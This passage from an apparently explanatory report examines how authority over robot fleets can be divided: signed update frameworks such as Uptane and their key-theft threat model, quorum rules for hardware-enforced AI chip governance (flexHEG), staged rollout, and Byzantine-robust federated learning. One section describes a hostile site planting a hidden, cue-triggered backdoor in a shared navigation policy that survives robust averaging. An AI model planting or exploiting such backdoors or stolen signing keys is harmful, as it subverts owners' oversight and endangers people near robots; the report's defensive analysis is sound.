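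These computers have to stay online, which makes their keys easier to steal than a key in a safe. A thief with enough renewal keys could keep the robots running after their owners try to stop them. But the keys should stop working at the end of the day that people approved, so that the fleet stops that evening at the latest.

Leases also help when the permission depends on the robot's software. In *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?*, the developer of RLSOK, an open-source project for robots that use the common ROS 2 software, points out that a program can keep running after someone has revoked its approval. RLSOK is meant to issue short-lived permits and check them again before every command. The first person to reply to the announcement had "no idea what this actually does". The project is still at an early stage, and its evaluation releases do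 not send commands to robots.

All these mechanisms depend on the robot's software checking its permissions. A lease will not stop a robot if an attacker has replaced the software that enforces it. Qin and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their role changes, since signatures control what the rest of the fleet will recognize but cannot physically restrain a robot.

### The nuclear precedent

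Armed forces have used shared approval for decades to protect nuclear weapons, which must work when the head of government orders their use and never otherwise. Under the two-person rule, the United States does not let anyone be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. In a missile control centre, two officers have to turn their keys at almost the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

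A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. The United States began installing these locks in the early 1960s, starting with weapons in Europe, where it worried that an ally's forces or a rogue officer might seize one. The people guarding the weapon do not normally have the code and must receive it from a higher authority. The two-person rule requires agreement between people in the same place, and the lock adds the consent of someone far away.

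The lock is inside the weapon, so a thief gains little by taking over the communications network. Robots should likewise count the signatures themselves, because if a server counts them and then signs the command, that server's key alone is enough to control the fleet.

The analogy is otherwise poor, because the nuclear rules divide the execution of an order but not the decision. An American president can order a launch without anyone else's consent, and the officers who turn the keys are there to confirm that the order is genuine, not to judge whether it is wise. In a fleet with five independent key holders, each holder is also supposed to judge whether the order is wise.

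A nuclear launch order would also be extraordinary, whereas a delivery fleet starts every morning, so the fleet's key holders are much more likely to approve out of habit. A locked nuclear weapon is in a safe state, so its lock doesn't need the careful stopping rules that a robot needs when it is crossing a street or lifting a patient.

The greatest difference is physical. Fences and armed guards protect nuclear weapons, and their designers made the locks very hard to bypass. A delivery robot stands on a public sidewalk, and its manufacturer regularly replaces its software. An update could remove the signature check, so a 3-of-5 rule for starting the fleet offers little protection if one person can install the update. Changes to the rules therefore need their own quorum.

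## Splitting the power to change a fleet's software and rules

Anyone who can install a fleet's updates can remove almost every other safeguard, including signature checks, leases, and the routine that gets a car out of an intersection. They could also program the robots to keep reporting that these safeguards are working.

A fleet needs updates to repair flaws like those in Unitree's humanoid robots, so it can't avoid this danger by refusing them. Its owners also can't count on keeping attackers out of the servers that distribute updates. In *Uptane* (2016), Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues list 17 companies and projects, including Microsoft, Adobe and Linux, whose software repositories attackers had broken into at least once. They assume that attackers will sometimes get in, so they designed their update framework for cars, also called Uptane, to limit what those attackers gain.

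### Two servers that have to agree

A modern car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, that run parts such as the brakes, the engine and the door locks. *zk-ScalHard* (2026) describes Uptane as the current industry standard for updating their software over the air. The latest version of the standard, 2.1.0 (June 2023), suggests that Uptane could also suit automated shuttles and autonomous aircraft.

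The carmaker runs two servers. One, the image repository, stores the software files, called images, each with a signed description that includes its name, length and digest. People run this repository and change it fairly rarely, so they can keep its most important private keys offline, on devices with no internet connection. Someone who breaks into the server won't find those keys.

The director repository decides which images each car gets. It looks up the car in a private database and signs a fresh list of images for it. It has to respond to cars at any hour, so its keys are kept online, where they are easier to steal.

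Each repository has four signing roles. The root role signs the root file, which lists the valid keys for all four roles, including its own. The targets role signs the descriptions of images. The snapshot role signs a list of the descriptions current at a given time, and the timestamp role signs a short notice identifying the newest snapshot. The root file also sets a threshold for each role, so a carmaker can require k-of-n approval for any of them.

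An update then proceeds as follows:

1. Each control unit signs a report of the software it is running, and the car's main computer sends these reports to the director.
2. The director compares the reports with its database and signs a list that assigns an image to each control unit by serial number.
3. The main computer gets the current time from a secure source. It then checks the signatures, version numbers and expiry dates on the director's root, timestamp, snapshot and targets files.
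4. It makes the same checks on the image repository's files.
5. It compares the two repositories' descriptions of each image, which must give the same name, length and digest.
6. It downloads the images, checks their digests and passes them on. Each control unit makes its own checks before it installs anything.

If a check fails, the car rejects the update and reports the failure. *zk-ScalHard* objects that the director must check 100 signatures every time a car with 100 control units reports in. At 0.09 milliseconds per signature, the speed Qin and colleagues measured for role changes, one processor would need about nine seconds to check the signatures from 1,000 such cars. The burden therefore matters more to a carmaker with millions of cars than to a delivery fleet.

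### What stolen keys are worth

Under Uptane, an attacker's gains depend on which server and keys the attacker controls:

| The attacker controls | What the attacker can do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Only the network | Block or delay updates | Cars reject altered files |
| The director | Withhold updates, or combine genuine images that do not work together | Cars reject images that the image repository has not signed |
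| The image repository | Publish a malicious image, or make updates fail | Cars install only images that the director lists |
| Both repositories | Install any software on any car | Nothing in Uptane |

The image repository can delegate some of its signing to suppliers. A thief with the director's keys, the image repository's timestamp and snapshot keys, and a brake supplier's key can replace the software in the brakes but not in the engine.

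These limits apply to computers that make the full comparison. A small control unit may check only the director's signature and rely on the main computer for the rest. Such a unit will accept any software from an attacker who has the director's keys and has taken over the main computer. Kuppusamy and colleagues therefore recommend the full comparison for every unit that affects safety.

The director must also choose which image to list. If it automatically listed the newest one in the image repository, a thief with that repository's keys would not need to attack the director.

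Uptane's threat model assumes that an attacker never controls both repositories at once. *ScalOTA* (2023), another design for vehicle updates, makes a similar assumption. The assumption fails if one administrator manages both repositories.

Some attacks, such as the freeze attack, don't require a forged signature. The attacker keeps resending the last genuine update a car received, so the car has no sign that a newer one has fixed a dangerous flaw. Expiry dates limit this attack. If the timestamp file is valid for one day, a car that receives yesterday's file again can detect that it has expired. The car still can't obtain the new software, but it can raise an alarm or stop driving.

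A car needs a trustworthy clock to detect that a file has expired, and many control units don't have one. Kuppusamy and colleagues solve this with a time server. Each unit sends the server a new random number, and the server signs that number together with the current time. An attacker can't reuse an old reply because its number won't match the new one.

In a replay attack, the attacker resends a genuine message at the wrong time or to the wrong car. The most dangerous form is a rollback, which reinstalls an old image with a known flaw. Cars prevent this by refusing any image with a lower release number than their current one. The serial numbers in the director's list stop an attacker from using one car's instructions on another. Even a message that there is nothing to install must identify the car, or an attacker could send copies of it to every car that needed a repair.

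### When one company holds every key

None of this restrains the carmaker, which may hold the keys to both repositories. Kuppusamy and colleagues present the director as a way to give the manufacturer "more complete control" over what its cars install. An executive who can give orders to both teams can have any software installed. Uptane therefore defends against the theft of signing keys but does not by itself divide authority.

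But the same mechanisms could divide authority if different organizations held the keys. Uptane allows more than two repositories, and a file in each car lists the repositories that must sign each image. A city could run a third repository and sign a robotaxi's software only after its own engineers had tested it. The image repository can also require two roles, such as a supplier and an independent safety assessor, to sign the same description.

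The file that lists the required repositories would then need as much protection as the software, because a carmaker that could edit it alone could remove the city and then install whatever it liked. The root keys need similar protection. A new root file is valid only with enough signatures from the old keys and enough from the new ones. This prevents an outsider from seizing the role, but it also means the existing holders choose their successors.

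Both the city and the carmaker would also have to examine what they sign, because Uptane does not cover malware hidden in an image before the rightful owner signs it. According to *Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2024), an extension called in-toto addresses this problem by verifying the software's supply chain.

### A separate list of trusted signers at each site

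Owners can also let each site where the robots work decide whose software to accept. A hospital might accept software only from publishers that a medical regulator has cleared, while a warehouse with the same robot arm prefers its own contractor. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each site keep its own list of accepted signers. Unlike Uptane, this design has no manufacturer at the top.

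A publisher signs a package that gives a robot a new capability and uploads it to a shared registry. The registry stores the package without checking the signature. At each site, a computer called a bridge fetches the package and verifies the signature, then looks for the publisher's public key in a local folder. The operator adds a publisher by copying a key into the folder and removes one by deleting the key. A site with no internet connection can bring in packages on a USB stick.

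Surprisingly, the bridge by default installs a package with a valid signature from an unknown publisher, showing only a warning. It rejects such packages only if the operator has turned on a strict mode, but it always rejects packages that someone has altered after signing.

Qin and colleagues built the system, wrote 80 software tests for it and simulated three sites on a laptop. The first site trusted publishers A and B, the second trusted A and C, and the third trusted only C. Publisher A had signed three packages, and B and C had signed one each. In strict mode, the first two sites accepted four packages each and the third accepted one. When the researchers added an attacker's key to the second site's folder, that site accepted a malicious package and the other two still refused it.

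They also ran 1,000 trials of each of five attacks. Strict mode rejected every package that came from an unknown publisher, had been altered, carried a forged signature or used a withdrawn key. It blocked 966 of the 1,000 attempts to install an old version with a known flaw. The other 34 succeeded because the software misread unusual version numbers, which should be easy to fix. But this protection is off by default, and without it all 1,000 attempts would have succeeded.

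A further experiment required signatures from two of three publishers, or from all three. The rejection rates were the same as with one signature, because none of the five attacks used a stolen key that the site still trusted, which is the case where a second signature would help. But the paper's limitations section lists packages with several signatures as future work, so it is unclear how complete this part is.

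Extra signers would also have to do more than approve what the publisher sends them. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in December 2020, intruders altered the company's network-management software before SolarWinds signed it, and about 18,000 customers received the altered version. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a site trusting SolarWinds would have accepted the package. They suggest, among other remedies, a signature from an independent party that checks how the software was built.

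Local control makes revocation slow. If a thief steals a publisher's key, someone has to delete it from the folder at every site. Qin and colleagues consider this adequate for a household robot but not for a warehouse with 1,000 robots. If one engineer could visit five sites a day, removing a key from 50 sites would take ten days.

A central list of withdrawn keys would be faster, and Qin and colleagues suggest distributing one. Centralizing this power would be fairly safe, since an attacker who took control of the list could block updates but not install anything.

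Sites with different lists of trusted signers will end up with different software. A security fix reaches only the sites that trust its signer, and the manufacturer has to support many combinations of packages. But this variety protects the fleet, because a bad package can't reach the sites that don't trust its signer.

When Serve bought the maker of the Moxi hospital robots, a hospital with its own list of trusted keys could have rejected packages signed with Serve's key. But if Serve had acquired the old signing key along with the company, the robots would still have accepted packages signed with that key. To prevent this, the hospital would have needed to delete the old key, and it would then have stopped receiving software fixes until it found another publisher it trusted.

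### A quorum that can change the quorum

Local lists don't suit rules that every robot should follow, such as a speed limit near schools. For those, the parties need a way to change one shared rule set together. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a proposal for AI chips in data centres, includes a detailed plan for doing this. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo, presents flexHEG as a way for countries to enforce agreements about AI.

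The plan puts a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. The processor checks computations against a rule set and can block those that break it. If someone forces the enclosure open, the chip permanently disables itself.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a secure processor that accepts an update to its rules only if at least k of n key holders approve it. The key holders might be governments. Adjusting a number within an agreed range could require a simple majority, and replacing the whole system could require a supermajority.

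An update can also change who the approvers are and how many must sign. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the proposal, the AI safety researcher Davidad calls this "a quorum to change the quorum". It would let an agreement begin with one country and admit others later without anyone replacing the chips.

Some holders could also use this power to take full control. If any three of five holders can approve every kind of update, those three can sign one that removes the other two. Changing who the holders are should therefore require more signatures than an ordinary update, and perhaps a delay so that a holder facing removal has time to object.

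Davidad also wants some updates to permanently restrict all later ones, so that the parties can make credible promises. The owners of a robot fleet might, for example, rule out any update that disables the local stop button. A mistake in a permanent rule would also be permanent, so such rules should be few and simple. Petrie and Aarne discuss a minimal fallback version that no authority could revoke, and warn that nobody could repair a security flaw in it without the users' cooperation.

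The parties also need a way to make owners install stricter rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that every version expire after a period such as three months, after which a chip without a new version would lock. In the paper's basic design, all approvers must sign each update, so a single approver could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

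To prevent this, a smaller number of approvers could be allowed to extend the life of the current version. But if one signature were enough, a country could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own chips. If an extension needed two of three approvers, two of them could threaten to refuse it unless the third met their demands. Aarne and Petrie suggest several partial remedies, including signing devices that cannot approve two conflicting versions.

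Davidad would like the system to allow updates perhaps every ten minutes, so that it could respond to an AI emergency. Governments could hardly negotiate a new rule in that time, so they would probably have to agree on emergency measures in advance and let a smaller group activate them.

Aarne and Petrie worry that the governments in charge could abuse such a system to advance their own interests. For example, a coalition might slow down a type of chip used mainly by one rival. Aarne and Petrie would confine enforcement to specialized AI chips, keep it off personal communication devices, and require broad consent for new rules. They would also guarantee every owner a basic level of computation, if that is technically possible. Davidad adds that the authorities should have no secret way to conduct surveillance or shut chips down.

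### What robots would need instead

The designers of flexHEG had data centres in mind, where chips stay in guarded buildings and locking one doesn't leave a robot blocking a street. Aarne and Petrie discuss drones only briefly and describe the idea as speculative. They note that a chip can hardly detect that it is controlling a drone, let alone "whether it is dropping packages or bombs", and they leave open how to turn arms-control commitments into rules that a machine can check. They also don't know how to stop an army from swapping the restricted chip for an ordinary one when war breaks out.

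The design would need at least three changes to work in a robot. The secure processor would have to control the path to the motors, or a thief could connect a different computer to them. If the robot's permission expired while it was crossing a street, it would have to finish crossing before it locked. Its tamper sensors would also have to distinguish an attack from an ordinary knock, since pedestrians shove delivery robots.

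The self-destruct mechanism would also need rethinking. The 2024 memo suggests nanothermite, a material that burns at very high temperatures, as one way to disable a chip. It also mentions a version that ignites automatically when the power fails, which would be dangerous in a sidewalk robot because a drained battery could set it off.

The voting rule is much easier to transfer to robots. A robot can count signatures on an update with an ordinary processor, which would protect it against a stolen key or a dishonest server. The special enclosure matters when the parties also need protection against someone with physical access to the robot, including its owner.

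### One update that reached everything

A valid update can still do a lot of damage. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file of new attack-detection rules to Windows computers running its Falcon software. According to CrowdStrike's later analysis, the rules required 21 input values but the program supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing one.

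CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the crash affected 8.5 million computers, many of them at airlines, hospitals and banks. Many crashed on every restart before they could receive the correction, so staff had to go from machine to machine and delete the file by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

Nobody had stolen a key, so requiring more signatures would have helped only if one of the signers had tested the file. Many customers had deliberately stayed one or two versions behind on the Falcon program, but this didn't protect them because the setting did not apply to detection-rule files. A robot company could make the same mistake by testing each new learned policy on a few robots while sending rule changes to the whole fleet at once.

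CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollout for these files, which means sending an update to a few machines first and continuing only if they work. A company with 1,000 robots might update 10 on the first day, 100 on the second and the rest on the third. A fault like CrowdStrike's would show up within minutes and disable 10 robots instead of 1,000.

Rare faults are much harder to catch this way. Suppose a new policy causes a dangerous error once in every 1,000 robot-days, on average. The chance of seeing at least one error during a trial is then:

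| Trial | Chance of seeing the error |
|---|---|
| 10 robots for one day | 1% |
| 100 robots for one day | 10% |
| 100 robots for one week | 50% |

A trial reveals even less about a fault that appears only in unusual conditions. A week of normal traffic in San Francisco would not have shown how Waymo's cars would behave when the traffic lights failed across the city.

Staged rollout also delays urgent repairs. Suppose attackers are using a flaw to take over ten robots an hour, and each one is out of service for two days. The company has a repair, but it has a 2 percent chance of disabling every robot that installs it, also for two days. Sending it to all 1,000 robots at once would lose an expected 0.02 × 1,000 × 2 = 40 robot-days of service. Each hour spent testing it first would lose 10 × 2 = 20 robot-days. Even a trial certain to reveal the defect would be worthwhile only if it took less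 than about two hours. If hijacked robots could injure people, the company should wait even less.

So an emergency more often calls for a very short trial than for no trial. If the vulnerable robots can stop safely, the owners can avoid much of the dilemma by halting them first and then repairing them in stages. This works for food delivery robots, but not for drones in flight.

Staging can also limit capture, but only if the robots enforce it. If the director alone decides which robots are in the first group, an attacker who controls the director can put the whole fleet in it. Robots outside the first group could instead require a second signature from an independent tester, who would sign only after seeing that group's results. In an emergency, a larger quorum could waive that requirement.

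Owners also need a way to undo a bad update. Kuppusamy and colleagues recommend that each control unit keep a copy of its previous software in case an attacker corrupts a download. The same copy could restore a robot after a genuine update crashes, as long as a separate program detects the crash and switches back to the old software.

A robot that rejects older versions to prevent rollback attacks may also reject the one its owners want to restore. The owners can sign the old software again with a higher release number, but this requires the image repository's offline keys, which may be in a safe in another city. Meanwhile, the director can stop offering the bad update within minutes, which protects robots that haven't installed it.

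## Training a shared robot policy without a central data owner

A signature on a learned policy shows who approved it, but the policy's behaviour depends largely on its training data. Usually one company collects recordings from all its robots and trains the policy on them. But a hospital may not want to share video of its patients, and a warehouse may not want to reveal its layout. Federated learning lets such sites train one policy together while each keeps its own recordings. McMahan, Moore and colleagues developed it at Google for phones, which also hold private data such as messages and photos (*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, 2016).

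### What the server still decides

Training proceeds in rounds. A server sends the current policy to all the sites or a random selection of them. Each site trains it further on its own recordings and returns an update containing new values for the policy's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The server combines the updates into a new policy for the next round.

Federated averaging, the standard way to combine updates, gives more weight to sites with more data. If site k has n_k of the n training examples in the round and returns the value w_k for some parameter, the new value is

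w = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k, summed over the sites in the round.

Suppose three hospitals have 100, 300 and 600 recordings and return the values 1.4, 1.0 and 0.9 for one parameter. The server weights each value by that hospital's share of the recordings, so the new value is 0.1 × 1.4 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.98. It repeats this for every parameter, and a robot policy can have billions.

No single party owns the data, but power over the result is far from evenly spread:

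| Step | Who decides | How they could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the starting policy | Server's operator | Start every site from a policy with a hidden flaw |
| Selecting sites for the round | Server's operator | Leave out sites whose influence it dislikes |
| Training on local data | Each site | Train on false or harmful examples |
| Reporting the number of examples | Each site | Exaggerate it to gain weight |
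| Combining the updates | Server's operator | Ignore some updates, or send out a different policy altogether |
| Installing the result | Whoever controls the robots' software | Force a bad policy on a site, or withhold a good one |

A central server therefore still controls what every robot learns, even though it never sees a recording. McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that the sites need to trust it to some extent. The sites could check its work by showing one another their updates and recomputing the average, but updates can leak private information. With one simple kind of language model, an update reveals exactly which words a phone's owner has typed.

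Sites could also send their updates anonymously, since the server doesn't need to know where each one came from. This would improve privacy but make it easier for one hostile site to pose as several.

### One hostile update among five

Suppose five sites with equal amounts of data return 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 50 for the same parameter, and the 50 comes from a hostile site. The mean is 54 ÷ 5 = 10.8, which is far from the honest sites' values.

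A hostile site that knows the other updates can also choose the resulting average. The four honest values add up to 4.0, so sending 11 would make the mean 3.0. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that one such site can do this to any fixed weighted average that gives every site some weight.

Robust combination rules limit this influence. The simplest is the median, the middle value when the updates are sorted, which is 1.0 here. A trimmed mean discards an equal number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Without the 50 and the 0.9, the average is about 1.03. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed both rules, applying them to each parameter separately.

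Krum, introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates. For n sites, of which up to f may be hostile, it scores each update by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the lowest score. Suppose five sites send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50, and f = 1, so each score uses two neighbours. Both updates of 1.0 score 0² + 0.1² = 0.01, those of 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.02, and the 50 scores about 4,800, so Krum selects 1.0.

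| Rule | Result for the five updates | Hostile sites it can tolerate out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.8 | None |
| Median | 1.0 | 9 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | As many as it trims from each end, at most 9 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 8 |

The median needs an honest majority, while Krum needs n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of members and f is the number that may be faulty or malicious. A group of controllers that must agree on a command needs n ≥ 3f + 1, so a group of 20 can tolerate six such members. Both the median and Krum tolerate more than six out of 20 because they rely on one reliable server to combine the updates. Blanchard and colleagues suggest running copies of the server on several computers to remove this weak point, but those computers would have to meet the 3f + 1 condition.

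An attack can do some damage even when the training rule tolerates it. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) shows that if f of n sites are hostile, no rule can guarantee a squared error below f ÷ (n − 2f) times the variance among the honest updates. With 20 sites, this multiplier is 1/8 if two are hostile and 2 if eight are. The more the honest sites differ from one another, the more harm an attacker can do without standing out.

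### Honest sites that look hostile

The same rules can ignore an honest site whose update is unusual. Suppose six hospitals return +1 for a parameter and five return −1, all honestly. The mean is about 0.09, but the median is +1 and Krum also selects +1, so the five hospitals that returned −1 have no influence on the result.

In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) measured this effect on handwritten digit recognition. They gave 20 computers very different data, with some digits much rarer than others, and included no attackers. Plain averaging reached 98.8 percent accuracy, Krum 89.9 percent and the median 80.4 percent. Models trained with the robust rules had mostly learned the two or three most common digits.

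An attacker can exploit this weakness without sending anything suspicious. In another test, five of 25 computers copied the updates of one honest computer, so no filter could have distinguished the copies from the original by their content. Accuracy fell to 37 percent with Krum and 64 percent with the median, compared with 93 percent for plain averaging.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose sorting the updates into small random groups, averaging each group and then applying the robust rule to the averages. An unusual site's update is more likely to influence the result because it is first averaged with others. But a hostile update contaminates its whole group. With 20 sites in groups of two, two hostile sites can contaminate two of the ten groups, which raises the hostile share from 10 to 20 percent.

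They also tested a rule that limits how far any one update can pull the result, without discarding any. With a starting guess of 1.0 and a limit of 0.5, the hostile 50 counts as 1.5, and the five updates average 1.1. This rule matched plain averaging when there were no attackers and came within about a point of it against the copying attack. For a fleet whose sites differ, it looks like a better choice than Krum or the median.

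### Fifteen simulated robots and no server

In *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology*, Pacheco, De Vos and colleagues (2024) replaced the central server with a blockchain, a shared record that can also run programs. They simulated 15 small wheeled robots that moved around a 5-by-5-metre arena with obstacles and learned to predict one another's paths. Each robot trained a small neural network on its own observations every 100 seconds. The robots jointly maintained the blockchain, and a program on it averaged the networks whenever seven robots had submitted theirs.

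Without further protection, a single faulty robot that sent random parameters stopped the group from learning. The researchers therefore gave each robot 21 tokens and required a deposit of five to submit a network. The program rejected a network and kept the deposit if the network's parameters differed from those of the last shared network by more than 0.05 on average, about five times the normal amount. It then ranked the seven accepted networks by how typical their distance from the shared network was, and moved tokens from the two lowest-ranked robots to the other five.

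The team varied the number and behaviour of the hostile robots and ran 18 or 20 simulations of each combination. Results depended heavily on what those robots did:

- **Random parameters.** The program rejected nearly all of them, and prediction errors were about the same with any number of faulty robots from zero to seven. Learning took longer, because fewer robots could contribute to each group of seven.
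- **Resending the previous shared network.** The group still learned, but more slowly as the number of hostile robots rose. With up to three of them, a fifth of the swarm, honest robots gained tokens at their expense. With four this was no longer reliable, and with five or more the hostile robots were likely to gain.
- **Guessing the next shared network without training.** These robots consistently gained more tokens than honest ones, especially when there were at least three. They did little visible damage in the experiment, but they could have saved up tokens and attacked later.

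The limit is probably three because four hostile robots, though a minority of the 15, would be a majority in a group of seven. If each group were chosen at random, all four would be in it about 2.6 percent of the time, so their chance of controlling at least one of 50 rounds would be about 73 percent. Seven hostile robots would have a majority in 40 percent of rounds. Waiting for more submissions would reduce this risk, but then a few disconnected robots could hold up everyone's training.

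The experiment shows that a swarm can combine updates without a central server, at least in simulation. Some decisions were still made centrally. The researchers chose the 0.05 limit, the size of the deposit and the rewards, and in a real fleet people would have to agree on these and be able to change them.

### From small networks to robot arms

The network in Brussels had only 2,848 parameters. Current robot policies are often vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements and have hundreds of millions or billions of parameters.

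In *FedVLA*, Miao, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot policy on four household tasks, such as opening a drawer and sorting pill bottles, with each task's data held by a separate participant. Each participant also kept the input and output parts of its model private. On a real robot arm, the federated policy succeeded in 63.3 percent of trials, compared with 63.4 percent for central training and 53.3 percent for plain federated averaging. The gain over plain averaging came partly from giving more weight to participants whose models used similar internal components. That may help training, but it also gives an unusual participant less influence.

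Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026) obtained much less encouraging results on real robots using DECENT-VLA, their open-source test software. They started from three publicly released policies and divided 40 simulated tasks among eight participants. They then trained one of the policies, π0.5, to stack coloured cubes with low-cost arms at two and at three physical sites.

| Policy and setting | Success after federated training | Success after central training |
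|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 91.0% | 96.75% |
| SmolVLA, simulation | 75.25% | 90.0% |
| π0.5, two real sites | 55.0% | 70.8% |
| π0.5, three real sites | 43.3% | 67.8% |

In simulation, the result seems to depend on how much the policy has learned beforehand. π0.5 was pretrained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, so each participant needed to change it only slightly, and the changes averaged well. SmolVLA was pretrained on about 100 hours. Its eight copies diverged much more during training, and their average performed worse than a single centrally trained policy. The half-point lead for π0.5 means little, since Duan and colleagues report the best score from several points in each simulated run.

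The real sites differed in ways the simulation left out. All the arms were the same model, but people had calibrated them differently and demonstrated tasks in their own ways. The wrist rotation positions recorded at two of the three sites were about 102 degrees apart and did not overlap. The federated policy usually reached for the correct cube but failed to grip it firmly or place it precisely. Converting every arm's readings to a common zero before training might remove part of this gap, though it wouldn't change the operators' habits.

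Miao and colleagues may have avoided the problem because their participants differed mainly in task, and the paper describes only one type of arm in one kind of setup. For a fleet spread over many buildings, the results from separate sites are the better guide. Neither study included hostile participants or tested the median or Krum. Two groups of honest arms with opposite wrist readings resemble the hospitals that return +1 and −1, so a robust rule could well widen the gap with central training.

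Model size is another obstacle to training without a server. Each submission in Brussels added about 16.7 kilobytes to the blockchain, while a full update to π0.5 is 7.24 gigabytes, more than 400,000 times as much. The Brussels robots' 16-gigabyte memory cards would hold only two such updates. Duan and colleagues cut the update to 0.24 gigabytes by training only a small set of added parameters. This did not reduce π0.5's final accuracy, but SmolVLA's success rate fell by another 20 points. A more practical design might keep only digests of the updates on the blockchain and store the updates elsewhere.

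### Hidden behaviour that survives averaging

Averaging can remove some of what the policy learned at only one site. When Duan and colleagues swapped the positions of objects in the simulated tasks, federated π0.5 succeeded 43 percent of the time and the centrally trained version 22.5 percent. They tentatively suggest that each participant's model had memorized its own layouts, and that averaging cancelled what the models did not share.

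*Navigation as Attackers Wish?* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2022) found that averaging does not cancel a behaviour planted by a hostile site. The simulated agents in the study followed written directions through homes, and each home trained on its own data. A hostile minority of homes taught the shared policy to ignore its directions whenever a particular visual cue appeared. The policy's scores on ordinary tests barely changed, so an operator who looked only at those scores would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

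Neither trimmed means nor Bulyan, which adds further filtering to methods such as Krum, removed the behaviour. Homes differ so much in layout and furniture that the server could not distinguish hostile updates from honest ones sent by unusual homes. Filtering sometimes made the problem worse by discarding honest updates, which gave the hostile ones more weight. Zhang and colleagues' defence looks for participants whose models no longer connect words with images properly. It made the hidden behaviour less frequent, but the behaviour still worked in a large share of cases.

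The planted behaviour probably survives because the cue never appears in honest homes, so training there doesn't counteract it. For the same reason, a hospital that tests a new policy in its own corridors is unlikely to discover the behaviour. Software signing doesn't help either, because the hostile site plants the behaviour before anyone signs the policy, as the SolarWinds intruders inserted their code before the company signed its software.

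A rule set that training cannot alter is a more dependable protection. If a robot may not enter a locked ward without a separate permission, it shouldn't matter what its policy has learned to do when it sees a certain poster. Rules limit the damage only where someone has written them in advance, so a robot could still take a wrong turn down a public corridor.

### What a right to refuse costs

A site can protect itself against an obviously bad policy by testing each new version and keeping the old one if the new one performs worse. This also limits the power of the server's operator, who could otherwise change every robot's behaviour at once. In Duan and colleagues' experiment, testing might well have shown a site that the shared policy gripped cubes less reliably than one it had trained alone. The real-arm tests did not compare the two, although a site would need that comparison.

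But if a site keeps refusing updates, its policy drifts away from the others. McMahan and colleagues averaged pairs of small networks trained on separate data. The average was better than either network when both had started from the same values, but much worse when they had started from different values. A site that skips one update is still close to the common starting point, but after many skipped updates, averaging its policy with the others may harm both.

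Robust rules add to the problem because they treat a site that has drifted as hostile. Suppose the shared network in Brussels had moved by an average of 0.01 per round in a steady direction. A robot that refused every new version out of caution and kept its old one would have reached the 0.05 limit after five rounds, and would then have lost its deposit each time it submitted.

When Duan and colleagues penalized each participant for moving away from the shared policy during training, π0.5's success rate fell from 97.5 to 94.25 percent. They also let participants share one part of the model and keep the rest private. This raised SmolVLA's success on each participant's own tasks to as much as 85.75 percent, compared with 75.25 percent for the fully shared policy on all 40 tasks. But the shared part failed every task when tested without a participant's private part, so a new hospital joining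 such a fleet could not simply download a working policy.

Whether the freedom to diverge outweighs these drawbacks depends mostly on whether the robots meet. Robots in two hospitals never share a corridor, so if their policies diverge, the hospitals mainly lose some of the benefit of each other's experience. As with separate lists of trusted signers, the variety also makes it harder for one bad update to reach every site. Delivery robots from different depots meet on the sidewalk, and they could block each other if half had learned to pass on the left and half on the right. Conventions about which side to pass on belong in the shared rule set, which a quorum can change for everyone, while the sites' policies can still differ in things like how to pick up a box.

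Refusals should also expire. A site might have four weeks to test a new policy, after which it would have to install the policy or show that its old one still passes the fleet's common safety tests. This would prevent the server's operator from imposing a bad policy overnight, and keep a site from continuing to run a dangerous old one because nobody had found time to test the replacement.

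## A robot swarm that shuts out its own faulty members

A robot can mislead a group with false measurements as well as with bad training updates. Suppose robots estimate some quantity by repeatedly averaging their own figure with their neighbours'. If one robot ignores its neighbours and reports zero every time, all the others' estimates gradually fall to zero.

*Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) describes a swarm that shuts out its faulty members without a central computer controlling it while it runs. The robots had to estimate how much of a floor was white. In the standard arena, 1.9 metres on each side, 25 percent of the 1,444 tiles were white and the rest were black. Each robot wandered at random, checked the colour beneath it once a second, and divided its white readings by all its readings. Strobel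 and colleagues acknowledge that a single robot could do this job, but the swarm's error is easy to measure because the correct answer is known.

### A ledger on every robot

Like the 15 simulated robots that trained a network together, these robots kept their shared records on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold copies of and none can secretly rewrite. Each entry carries its sender's signature, and the computers group entries into blocks. Every block contains a digest of the previous one, so changing an old entry would break the link to the later blocks.

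A smart contract is a program stored on such a ledger. Every robot runs it on the same entries in the same order, so they all get the same result without a server. Strobel and colleagues ran the software of Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, on a private network made up of the robots.

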